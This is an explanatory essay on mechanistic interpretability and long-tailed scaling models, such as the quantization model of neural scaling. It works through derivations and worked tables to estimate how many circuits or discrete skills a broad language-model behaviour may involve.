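# Quanta and long-tail models of skills, and how many circuits a broad behaviour needs

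## Circuits, behaviours and long-tailed frequencies

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside such networks, explains some of what they do in terms of circuits, which are small sets of internal components that together carry out one task. Researchers have traced circuits for repeating a phrase, working out who received a gift in a sentence, and making a verb agree with its subject, usually with prompts of nearly identical form. It is not yet clear how much of the same behaviour these circuits explain in ordinary text. The quantization model of neural scaling, a hypothesis from 2023, gives one reason to expect that they explain only a little. According to this hypothesis, a model's ability consists of a great many separate skills, a few used constantly and most rarely needed.

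### Predicting a token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. For example, if the text runs "The cat sat on the" and the next token is "mat", a model that gives "mat" a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on that token. The loss is 3 bits at a probability of 1/8, 10 bits at 1/1,024, and zero if the model was certain of "mat". The loss that developers quote for a model is the mean over a very large number of tokens, and it can fall steadily while the loss on any particular token stays flat or drops all at once.

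The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter, which measure how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. In practice L is an average over many tokens, but a researcher can also compute the gradient for one token alone. This per-token gradient shows which parameters would have to change, and in which direction, for the model to predict that token better. If two tokens have similar gradients, similar changes would improve the model's predictions of both,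 which is why some researchers look for skills by clustering gradients.

### Circuits and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, at every token position, and each layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a head "attends" to the positions it reads from most strongly. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) then transform the information at each position separately. The network's activations are the values that pass through these parts on a given input.

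A circuit is a subset of these components, together with the connections between them, that carries out some computation on given inputs. That computation is a mechanism, a part of the network's computation that does one identifiable job. There is no agreed formal definition of a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word for whatever organisation of activations and transformations produces a particular behaviour. Under that definition, a behaviour could have one mechanism by definition, however unrelated its parts were, so the narrower sense is more useful for counting mechanisms.

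The standard example is the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head tends to continue with "sat on the mat". This requires two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "sat" now includes the information that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the later head uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises its probability as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because the token to be copied and the second "cat" share no information until the earlier head has written it.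 The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues test for it with repeated random sequences, where memorised facts about word order don't help.

Heads and MLP blocks are often too coarse as units, because even a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for some property of the input, such as the text being in French. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list. Researchers hope that each direction will have one meaning. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these directions may be illusory or have no causal role, and that a direction which steers a behaviour need not be the network's only representation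 of it.

### From a template to a behaviour

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of the work on circuits with a task called indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. One template, listed in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from him, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.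 When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the model kept 87% of its margin in favour of the right name.

Researchers use templates to make prompts line up word for word, which they need for a clean measurement of what a head contributes. They measure this by replacing the head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt, or with an average over many prompts, and observing how the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues computed their averages separately within each template, since the same position holds a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

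The drawback is that the prompts define the behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that in this line of work, a capability is a dataset of queries, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A score of 87% on 15 templates does not show how well the circuit accounts for other sentences. Wang and colleagues did test prompts slightly outside their templates. When they inserted a sentence that repeated Mary's name ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small now preferred John in 23% of cases. They had guessed from the circuit that a second duplicated name would cause errors, which counts in the circuit's favour, but they also observed attention to the repeated name that their analysis did not cover.

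The behaviours that people care about are much broader than this, such as keeping track of who did what in any passage, or refusing harmful requests however a user words them. In-context learning, a model's ability to use what came earlier in its input, is a good example of the gap between circuits and broad behaviours. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text, and proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in models of any size. Their evidence was causal for small models without MLP blocks and mainly correlational for large ones. Other researchers soon proposed that a different group, function-vector heads, explains the same ability, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two.

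Several recent papers test whether a circuit still works when the prompt changes, with conflicting results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used 600 prompts from each of several variants of a task to find a circuit, and 200 more to check it. Each circuit also reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes two groups of subject–verb agreement templates whose circuits share almost no connections, and concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that even the indirect-object prompts split into families according to their format, although different families share some routing between heads.

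By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) presents an agreement circuit that also works on other templates, natural sentences and 36 unfamiliar verbs, and fails mainly when an adverb comes just before the verb. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that, in models that grade text, rewording the grading instruction changes the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data does.

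Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Two circuits may share few connections and still do the same thing, so low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes a control with two known mechanisms. Six small models learned to answer a query in one of two ways, depending on a cue token. They either found the query earlier in the prompt and copied what followed, or recalled the answer from a fixed table. Circuits for the same route shared 79% of their parts and circuits for different routes shared 21%, against 14% expected from their size alone. A circuit for one route also did poorly on the other. But on two ordinary language tasks, circuits found on prompts with common words worked well on prompts with rare words, and vice versa, with scores of 0.81 to 0.99, where 1 is full transfer. By the standard of transfer, the failures in *Data-driven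 Circuit Discovery* are better evidence for several mechanisms than the disjoint circuits in *Demystifying Variance*. However, changing word frequency is milder than changing sentence structure, so the high transfer scores do not establish whether one mechanism covers a whole behaviour.

### Three meanings of "many mechanisms"

Saying that a behaviour has many mechanisms can mean that the model uses different ones on different inputs. Experiments show this fairly directly for copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a set of heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, separate from the familiar induction heads that copy one token at a time. They gave models such as Llama-2-7b lists of ten words to repeat or translate and disabled one set of heads at a time. Without the token-copying heads, the model could no longer repeat random tokens but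 could still translate. Without the meaning-copying heads, it became less accurate on translation, synonyms and antonyms but still repeated random tokens correctly. The effect of removing the token-copying heads was less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b. Someone who studied copying only on random tokens would have missed the meaning-copying heads.

It can also mean that several mechanisms act at once on a single input. When Feucht and colleagues asked the model to simply copy English words, it succeeded with either set of heads disabled, because the other set was enough. The indirect-object circuit has a similar redundancy: one pair of heads detects the repeated name directly, and a pair of induction heads delivers the same signal by another path. Such redundancy makes mechanisms hard to count. After Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the name to the output,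 the model's margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. Whether to count those backup heads as a mechanism of the intact model is partly a matter of convention.

The remaining sense concerns the researcher's account rather than the network, since several descriptions may fit one computation equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, several interpretations of what the neurons computed fit a single circuit, and two different algorithms passed the standard causal tests. Some of those circuits may be real duplicates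 inside the network, but the competing interpretations of a single circuit are only alternative descriptions of it.

Circuit multiplicity is the number of distinct mechanisms a model uses across all the inputs that count as one behaviour. It includes both mechanisms that handle different inputs and mechanisms that work together on the same input. Because it is a property of the network, competing descriptions of a single computation do not increase it, though they make any particular count less certain.

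### Power laws

How much a circuit from one template leaves out depends on how often the model needs its other mechanisms, and so on how those frequencies are distributed. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Word frequency is a familiar example. Suppose that the words in an idealised text are ranked from most to least common, and that each word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. If the text has 10,000 different words, the most common word makes up about 10% of it, the word at rank 10 about 1%, the word at rank 100 about 0.1% and the word at rank 1,000 about 0.01%. On a rank-frequency plot, which shows frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, these points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent, here −1.

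Such a distribution has a long tail. In the same idealised text, the ten most common words account for 30% of the text and the top hundred for 53%. The 9,000 least common words still account for 23%, although each makes up less than 0.011%. If frequency halved at each step down the ranking instead, the first ten words would cover 99.9% of the text, leaving a tail small enough to ignore.

Power laws also describe how language models improve with size. A neural scaling law is an empirical relation between a model's mean loss and the resources that went into it. According to Simon and colleagues, within one family of architectures the loss falls as a predictable power of the number of parameters or the amount of training data or computation, which is again a straight line on logarithmic axes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an exponent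 of about 0.083 for the number of parameters in Pythia, a family of openly available models. At that rate, ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 17%, and halving the loss would take about 4,000 times the parameters. The power law fit the six smaller models well but not the largest.

Nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law. Michaud and colleagues proposed that it does so because the frequencies with which text requires a model's separate skills also follow a power law. Simon and colleagues list this among several candidate explanations, and note that none can yet reliably predict the exponent in advance for realistic models.

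## Models in which skills are discrete and their frequencies long-tailed

The quantization model consists of three conjectures and a short calculation. Michaud and colleagues begin with the variety of things that a network must be able to do to predict text. Continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, for example, and continuing a conversation between two physicists takes some physics. They call the basic units of this ability quanta, by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy, and define a quantum as an indivisible computational module that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. They conjecture that:

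1. prediction problems such as this one decompose into a list of quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not, and the network's performance depends only on which ones it has;
2. some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and scaling up takes it further down the same list, which they call the Q Sequence;
3. the frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law.

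Michaud and colleagues consider it their riskiest assumption that everything a network learns is discrete.

### How the loss falls as quanta accumulate

The use frequency of a quantum is the share of tokens that it helps to predict. For the quantum at rank k in the Q Sequence, the model sets this frequency to

p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. If α is 1, for instance, the first quantum serves 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%.

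Two simplifications make the loss easy to calculate. One is that every token depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after inherited traits that depend on a single gene, and call tokens that draw on several quanta polygenic. The other is that all quanta are equally helpful when they apply, and lower the loss on their own tokens from b to a. A network with the first n quanta then has a loss of a on the tokens that those quanta serve and b on all the others:

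L(n) = a·[p(1) + … + p(n)] + b·[p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Because the frequencies add up to 1, this is the same as

L(n) = a + (b − a)·[p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The lowest loss that the network can reach is a. Its excess loss, the amount above a, is proportional to the share of tokens whose quantum it lacks. Replacing the sum by an integral from n to infinity gives

L(n) − a ≈ (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

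so the excess loss falls as n^(−α). In the example with α = 1, the quanta after the tenth serve 5.8% of tokens (the integral gives 6.1%) and those after the hundredth serve 0.6%. Ten times as many quanta leave a tenth of the excess loss. Each new quantum causes a sudden improvement on its own tokens, but these improvements are so numerous and mostly so small that their average looks smooth.

The assumption that all quanta are equally beneficial matters little. Suppose that before a network learns a quantum, it can only guess the relevant token from how common that token is. Its loss is then −log p(k), which is higher for rarer quanta. Michaud and colleagues show that this adds a term proportional to n^(−α)·log n to the loss, and that the loss curve still approaches a power law as n grows.

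The restriction to one quantum per token is more important. If several quanta help with the same token and their contributions to the loss add, the total is still a sum over quanta and the calculation still holds. It fails if one quantum is useless without another. Michaud and colleagues accept that quanta may depend on each other in a hierarchy, in which case use frequency alone would not determine the order in which quanta are learned.

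### From quanta to parameters and data

Nobody can observe n, the number of quanta, directly, so comparing the model with experiments requires relating n to something measurable. Michaud and colleagues relate it to network size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^(−α).

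For data scaling, they assume that a network learns a quantum once it has trained on at least τ examples that require it. A training set of D examples includes about D·p(k) that require quantum k, so the last quantum the network learns is the n for which D·p(n) = τ. Since p(n) is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this into n^(−α) gives an excess loss that falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

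The exponent for data is thus α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α. If α is 1, learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data, because the quantum at rank 100 is a hundred times rarer than the one at rank 10. This argument applies to a network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset. For a network trained on each example only once, Michaud and colleagues reach the same exponent by assuming that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its use frequency.

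In this model, parameters and data separately limit how many quanta a network can learn, and it learns as many as the tighter limit allows. However, Michaud and colleagues point out that with real networks, larger ones learn more from the same data, so developers can trade parameters against data.

These derivations require only a list of items whose frequencies follow a power law and a rule for when the learner has acquired each item. A lookup table with one row per item would produce the same curve, because no step depends on what is inside the network. The claim that quanta are modules in the network is therefore separate from the explanation of scaling, and most of the related models omit it.

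### Related models with a long tail

The closest predecessor is the model in *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021). Every example contains one feature that determines the right answer, and the learner memorises a feature the first time it appears. The probability that the kth feature, which has frequency p(k), has not appeared after D examples is (1 − p(k))^D, so the learner's expected error is the sum of p(k)·(1 − p(k))^D over all features. If the frequencies fall as k^(−(α+1)), this error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

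Hutter's exponent is the same as the quantization model's, although his learner needs only one example of each feature. Requiring τ examples rescales D but doesn't change the exponent, so we can't tell from a scaling exponent whether a skill takes one example or a thousand to learn. (A later paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), gives Hutter's exponent as 1/(1+α), but that is the rate at which the number of learned features grows.) Hutter also tried a word-classification task on the first 20,469 words of a book, and a power law fit the learning curve reasonably well but not perfectly. His features are properties of the data, and the learner needs only a lookup table.

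Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization? A Short Tale about a Long Tail* (2020) instead addresses why networks that generalise well also memorise odd training examples. Feldman supposes that the data consist of many subpopulations, most of them rare. If a training set of D examples includes exactly one from some subpopulation, the learner cannot tell whether that example is an outlier or the only representative of a group that makes up about 1/D of future data. He proves that when the frequencies have a long tail, failing to fit such an example adds an expected error of the order of 1/D. There may be a great many such examples, so a learner has to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, so it implies nothing about how a network stores what it memorises.

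Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), assume that each piece of text draws on several skills from an underlying list, rather than that each prediction needs one skill. They define a network's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about the pieces of text that use that skill. They take the scaling law as given and calculate how competence at skills, and at combinations of skills, should improve as the loss falls.

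A list of 1,000 skills contains about 41 billion sets of four, far too many for a network to hold a separate module for each. A network that handles a large variety of situations may therefore have far fewer mechanisms, which it reuses in different combinations. Arora and Goyal identify skills by the text that requires them, and their argument does not assume that each skill has its own place in the network.

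None of these models explains why frequencies in the data should follow a power law. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive the power law. He pictures the possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and joins two neighbouring points if the same function would handle both, so joined points form clusters. He treats the pattern of joins as random, reasoning that the format of the input (letters or pixels, say) has little to do with its meaning.

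Brill uses percolation theory, which physicists developed to study how randomly occupied sites on a lattice connect. As more sites are joined, small clusters merge until one giant cluster forms. At the threshold where the giant cluster first appears, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) if the lattice has six or more dimensions. He concludes that the cluster at rank k has a size proportional to k^(−2), which is the power law of the quantization model with α = 1.

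Brill's step from cluster sizes to ranks looks doubtful. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as it is, but Brill uses the share of grid points in such clusters, which gives large clusters extra weight. Counting each cluster once gives sizes that fall with rank k only as k^(−2/3), too slowly for the frequencies in an infinite list to add up to 1. His simulations agree with his theory, but he grew each simulated cluster outwards from a starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way.

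Another part of Brill's model does not depend on this step. A network has to approximate a function over each cluster. If it approximates quickly, it masters each cluster almost at once, and the loss depends on how many clusters it has reached, as in the quantization model. If it approximates slowly, it uses most of its capacity to refine a few large clusters. Brill estimates that a standard type of network is near the boundary between these two regimes, so learning a skill all at once or not at all is a limiting case. He treats clusters as structure in the data and leaves to future work whether networks learn features that match them.

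| Model | Unit | When the learner has it | Is the unit a module in the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Quantum | After a threshold number of examples, if there is capacity | Yes, by definition, though the derivation of the loss does not need this |
| Hutter | Feature that determines the answer | After one example | No, a property of the data |
| Feldman | Subpopulation | When it fits the group's examples, sometimes only one | No, a property of the data |
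| Arora and Goyal | Skill, several to each piece of text | Gradually, as the loss falls | Not claimed; the text that needs a skill identifies it |
| Brill | Cluster of inputs that one function can handle | Gradually or almost at once, depending on the network | Left open; the cluster itself is in the data |

A long tail in the data need not produce a long tail of mechanisms. For example, the pairs of tokens that an induction head copies have a long-tailed distribution, and each pair would be a separate feature in Hutter's model, but one mechanism copies them all. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post on deep learning theory, attributes scaling laws mainly to increasingly rare features in natural datasets, and only secondarily to network architecture. If that is right, we can learn much more from scaling laws about data than about how a network organises its computation.

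### Power laws without discrete skills

Other theories derive a power law without a list of skills. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), treat a network as approximating a continuous function. Natural inputs have many coordinates but vary in far fewer independent ways, so they can be described as lying on a manifold of low dimension D′. If a network with N parameters divides this manifold into about N cells, each cell has sides of length about N^(−1/D′).

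If the network fits a constant within each cell, its error is proportional to the cell's side length, and its squared error falls as N^(−2/D′). If it fits a sloping plane instead, the error is proportional to the square of that length, and the squared error falls as N^(−4/D′). The second rate applies to many networks, because they compute functions made of flat, sloping pieces. On this account, an exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions and an exponent of 0.34 to about 12. Adding parameters makes the same approximation finer, and there is no moment at which the network acquires a new skill.

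Another approach uses kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from the training examples, weighted by a measure of similarity called a kernel. Under certain conditions, very wide neural networks behave in much the same way. A kernel decomposes into eigenmodes, patterns over the whole input space, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that governs how readily the learner picks it up. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan express the error as a sum over these eigenmodes in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020).

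If the contributions of the eigenmodes follow a power law, the error left after the learner picks up the leading ones is the tail of a power-law sum. The arithmetic is the same as for quanta, but the learner picks up an eigenmode gradually, the eigenmode may affect predictions on every input, and no separate component implements it. Michaud and colleagues themselves allow that a smooth process of this kind might explain gradual improvement more simply than a large number of discrete quanta behind each prediction.

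Data can have a power-law tail that does not determine the exponent of the learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies synthetic data from grammars, in which rules expand symbols into shorter-range symbols over several levels. When the frequencies of the rules follow a power law, the learning curve for classification is also a power law, with an exponent that depends on those frequencies. For next-token prediction, however, the paper derives an exponent that depends only on the hierarchy, not on rule frequencies.

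A power-law loss curve alone therefore cannot show that a network contains many mechanisms. The curve could come from many modules, from a few general mechanisms that handle many cases, or from the steady refinement of a single function. Researchers also need an independent reason to think that the network learns skills separately before they can safely infer the skills' frequencies from the curve's slope.

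### The Chinchilla exponents

The quantization model predicts that if the scaling exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data is α/(1+α), because the same α governs both. Several other theories predict that the two exponents are equal. Michaud and colleagues surveyed earlier measurements and found that most of the results from one study had a smaller exponent for data, as their model predicts, but they judged the evidence as a whole too messy to settle the question.

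The paper's own measurements on Pythia fit its theory only loosely. The exponent of 0.083 for parameters implies an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06.

The best-known measurement comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used the results to choose the size of a larger model called Chinchilla. One of their methods was to fit the loss with the formula

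L = E + A/N^α₁ + B/D^α₂

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Because the formula separates out E, its exponents describe the excess loss, as the quantization model requires. The Pythia exponent describes the mean loss itself, which helps to explain why it is so much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25. The measured 0.28 is a little closer to 0.25 than to 0.34, the value it would have if the two exponents were equal. Michaud and colleagues counted this as mild support for the model.

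The support disappeared when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure, and left out five outliers. Their exponents were 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. Given that parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.258. The fitted value is nearly five standard errors higher, allowing for the uncertainty in the parameter exponent and treating the two errors as independent. The results are consistent with equal exponents.

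There are good reasons to prefer the refit. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their optimiser had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that confidence intervals as narrow as those originally reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original formula gives an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refitted formula gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. However, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted their formula to numbers they read off a graph, with losses accurate to only about 0.01.

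The refit counts against the simple version of the quantization model, but it does not show which assumption is wrong. One possibility is that rarer quanta take up more parameters than common ones. The data exponent does not depend on capacity in this model, so a value of 0.366 implies that α is about 0.58. To match the parameter exponent of 0.348, a model with ten times the parameters would then hold only about four times as many quanta. This change fits both measured exponents and keeps the quanta discrete.

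Brill also questions the assumption that a network's usable capacity is proportional to its number of parameters. He notes that if capacity grows in line with the network's width, his predicted exponent for parameters drops from 1 to about 0.39, close to the refitted value. His predicted exponent for data is 0.5, well above the measured 0.37, but he intends his exponents as limits for an ideal learner, so he takes the shortfall as a sign that language models could use data more efficiently. Because capacity and learning efficiency can enter the calculation in so many ways, almost any pair of exponents is compatible with some model of discrete skills. Even if the refitted exponents had matched the original formula, the match would have been weak evidence.

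## What the models imply about the number of mechanisms in a behaviour

The quantization model describes a whole network, but we can also apply it to a single behaviour. To do so, we treat the behaviour as a set of tokens, such as those that require the network to work out who did what, and ask how many quanta help to predict them. If each quantum is a separate mechanism, that number is the behaviour's circuit multiplicity.

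Michaud and colleagues did not calculate such numbers. Except where a source is named, the figures below are new calculations from their formulas. They are based on the assumptions that quanta exist and that their frequencies follow a power law.

### How many quanta account for most of the gain

Call the difference in loss between a network with no quanta and one with all of them the possible gain. From the formula for excess loss, the share of this gain that a network still lacks after learning the first n quanta is about

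n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

We can set this equal to any share s and solve for n:

n ≈ (s·α·ζ(α+1))^(−1/α)

The number of quanta needed is very sensitive to α because of the exponent −1/α. Halving the missing share takes about 6 times as many quanta if α is 0.4, and about 4,200 times as many if α is 0.083.

| Share of the possible gain still missing | Quanta needed if α = 0.4 | Quanta needed if α = 0.083 |
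|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2,400 |
| 20% | 33 | 150 million |
| 10% | 184 | 600 billion |

The number of quanta needed depends heavily on which exponent is right. Michaud and colleagues used 0.4 for a synthetic task and measured 0.083 on Pythia. The Pythia figure is probably too low, because it describes the mean loss rather than the excess loss. The refit of the Chinchilla data gave a parameter exponent of 0.348, which would make the three entries in the table 4, 59 and about 430. The refitted data exponent implies an α of 0.58, at which about 31 quanta leave only 10% missing. Plausible readings of published scaling laws therefore give anywhere from a few dozen quanta to hundreds of billions.

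A real network has a limited number of quanta, so we can also count how many supply most of the gain it has achieved. With α at 0.083, a network with a million quanta has about 70% of the possible gain. Its first hundred quanta supply half of the achieved gain and its first 83,000 supply 90%, while the remaining 917,000 supply the last 10%. In a network of the same size with α at 0.4, about 170 quanta supply 90% of the achieved gain.

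The million is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how many quanta a language model holds. In recent papers that use the model, the number also depends on more than size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the number of parameters and the amount of unique training text together limit how many quanta a network learns, and repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues that an architecture that can express more kinds of computation will learn more discrete tasks from the same budget of parameters and tokens.

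### How many quanta a set of prompts reveals

Researchers find mechanisms by running a network on prompts, so they can find only the mechanisms the network uses on those prompts. If each prompt is drawn at random from ordinary text and requires a single quantum, how many different quanta will m prompts require?

Ecologists face the same problem when they use a limited sample to estimate how many species live in a forest. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) treats it as throwing balls into boxes. If each ball lands in box k with probability p(k), all m balls miss that box with probability (1 − p(k))^m, so the expected number of boxes with at least one ball is the sum of 1 − (1 − p(k))^m over all boxes. The paper shows that with infinitely many boxes, this number keeps growing as m increases, but always more slowly than m.

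The number of distinct quanta revealed grows more slowly than the number of prompts, at a rate that depends on how many quanta have frequencies above a small threshold. *Asymptotic behavior of the number of distinct values in a sample* (2021) credits this result to a 1967 paper by Karlin. Roughly, m prompts reveal the quanta whose frequency is at least 1/m. In the quantization model, the frequency p(k) of the kth most common quantum is above 1/m for k up to about (m/ζ(α+1))^(1/(α+1)), so the number of quanta revealed grows as m^(1/(1+α)). Ten times as many prompts reveal about 8.4 times as many quanta if α is 0.083, and 5.2 times as many if α is 0.4.

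Those ratios are for an unlimited list of quanta. If the network has only a million, growth slows down sooner, especially when α is small, because the missing tail would have contributed so much:

| Prompts | Distinct quanta if α = 0.4 | Distinct quanta if α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 190 | 560 |
| 10,000 | 980 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,900 | 26,000 |
| 1 million | 24,000 | 150,000 |
| 10 million | 108,000 | 600,000 |

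For someone who wants to explain the behaviour, the number of quanta may matter less than the chance that the next prompt will require one not yet seen. After 10,000 prompts, this chance is still about 33% if α is 0.083 and 7% if α is 0.4. It is the same sum as the expected error of Hutter's learner. It can also be estimated without knowing α, because the formulas in Gnedin and colleagues' survey imply that it almost exactly equals the expected share of prompts in the sample whose quantum turned up only once. If a third of the prompts in a sample each use a quantum that no other prompt in the sample uses, about a third of new prompts will use one that the sample lacks.

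All this assumes that prompts are independent draws from ordinary text, which prompts made from a template are not. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 prompts, for example, came from only 15 templates and may all have required the same few quanta. For finding new mechanisms, the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 100,000.

The assumption that each prompt depends on one quantum is also too simple, since most tokens in ordinary text seem to depend on several. If so, the same number of prompts would involve more quanta, but the researcher would have to separate quanta that always appear together.

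### Whether a single behaviour has a tail of its own

The calculations so far concern all the text a network can predict. They carry over to a single behaviour under a simple condition. Suppose that a behaviour draws on every M-th quantum in the Q Sequence, so that its quanta have the ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on. The frequency of the j-th of these is

p(jM) = (jM)^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1) = M^(−(α+1)) · p(j)

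The factor M^(−(α+1)) is the same for every j, so the relative frequencies within the behaviour are exactly those of the whole sequence, and the first table applies unchanged. The behaviour is rarer than text as a whole, but its tail is just as long. This is also roughly true if the behaviour's quanta are a random sample from the sequence.

Nothing guarantees that a behaviour's quanta are scattered so evenly. Compare three behaviours in a network with a million quanta, with α at 0.083. Each draws on 1,000 quanta:

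| Ranks of the behaviour's quanta | Quanta that supply 90% of its gain |
|---|---|
| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, … up to 1,000,000 | about 370 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … up to 1,000,000 | 4 |
| 999,001 to 1,000,000 | 900 |

The behaviour in the second row has quanta all along the sequence, but they are spaced further apart as they become rarer. Its frequencies fall as j^(−2.166) instead of j^(−1.083), so four mechanisms cover nearly all of it. In the third row, the quanta are neighbours in the sequence with almost equal frequencies, so they all matter about equally and a circuit for one explains a thousandth of the behaviour.

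Michaud and colleagues use this distinction between scattered and neighbouring quanta to explain why networks improve gradually on some tasks and suddenly on others. If the quanta a task needs are spread widely along the Q Sequence, networks learn a few more of them as they grow, and performance rises steadily. If the task needs only one quantum, or several that are close together, performance jumps at a particular scale.

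A jump is therefore very weak evidence of how many mechanisms are involved. If the number of quanta is proportional to the number of parameters, a network would acquire all 1,000 quanta in the third row as it grew by 0.1%. Successive models in families such as Pythia differ in size by much more than that, so a behaviour with a thousand mechanisms would look the same as a behaviour with one on a plot of performance against size.

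### Whether a broad behaviour must have many mechanisms

The quantization model does not determine how quanta are divided among behaviours, so it does not by itself imply that a broad behaviour needs many of them. A separate argument that some behaviours do is most convincing for factual knowledge. In a 2023 interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud gives the example of completing "Max Tegmark is a physicist at", and guesses that knowing this fact might help with one prediction in a million or in a billion. If α is 0.083, these frequencies correspond to ranks of about 33,000 and 20 million. A network cannot infer one physicist's employer from another's, so it has to store each such fact. By the 2023 definition, retrieving a fact can be a quantum. A behaviour as broad as answering questions about people would then have a very large number of quanta,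 however capable the network.

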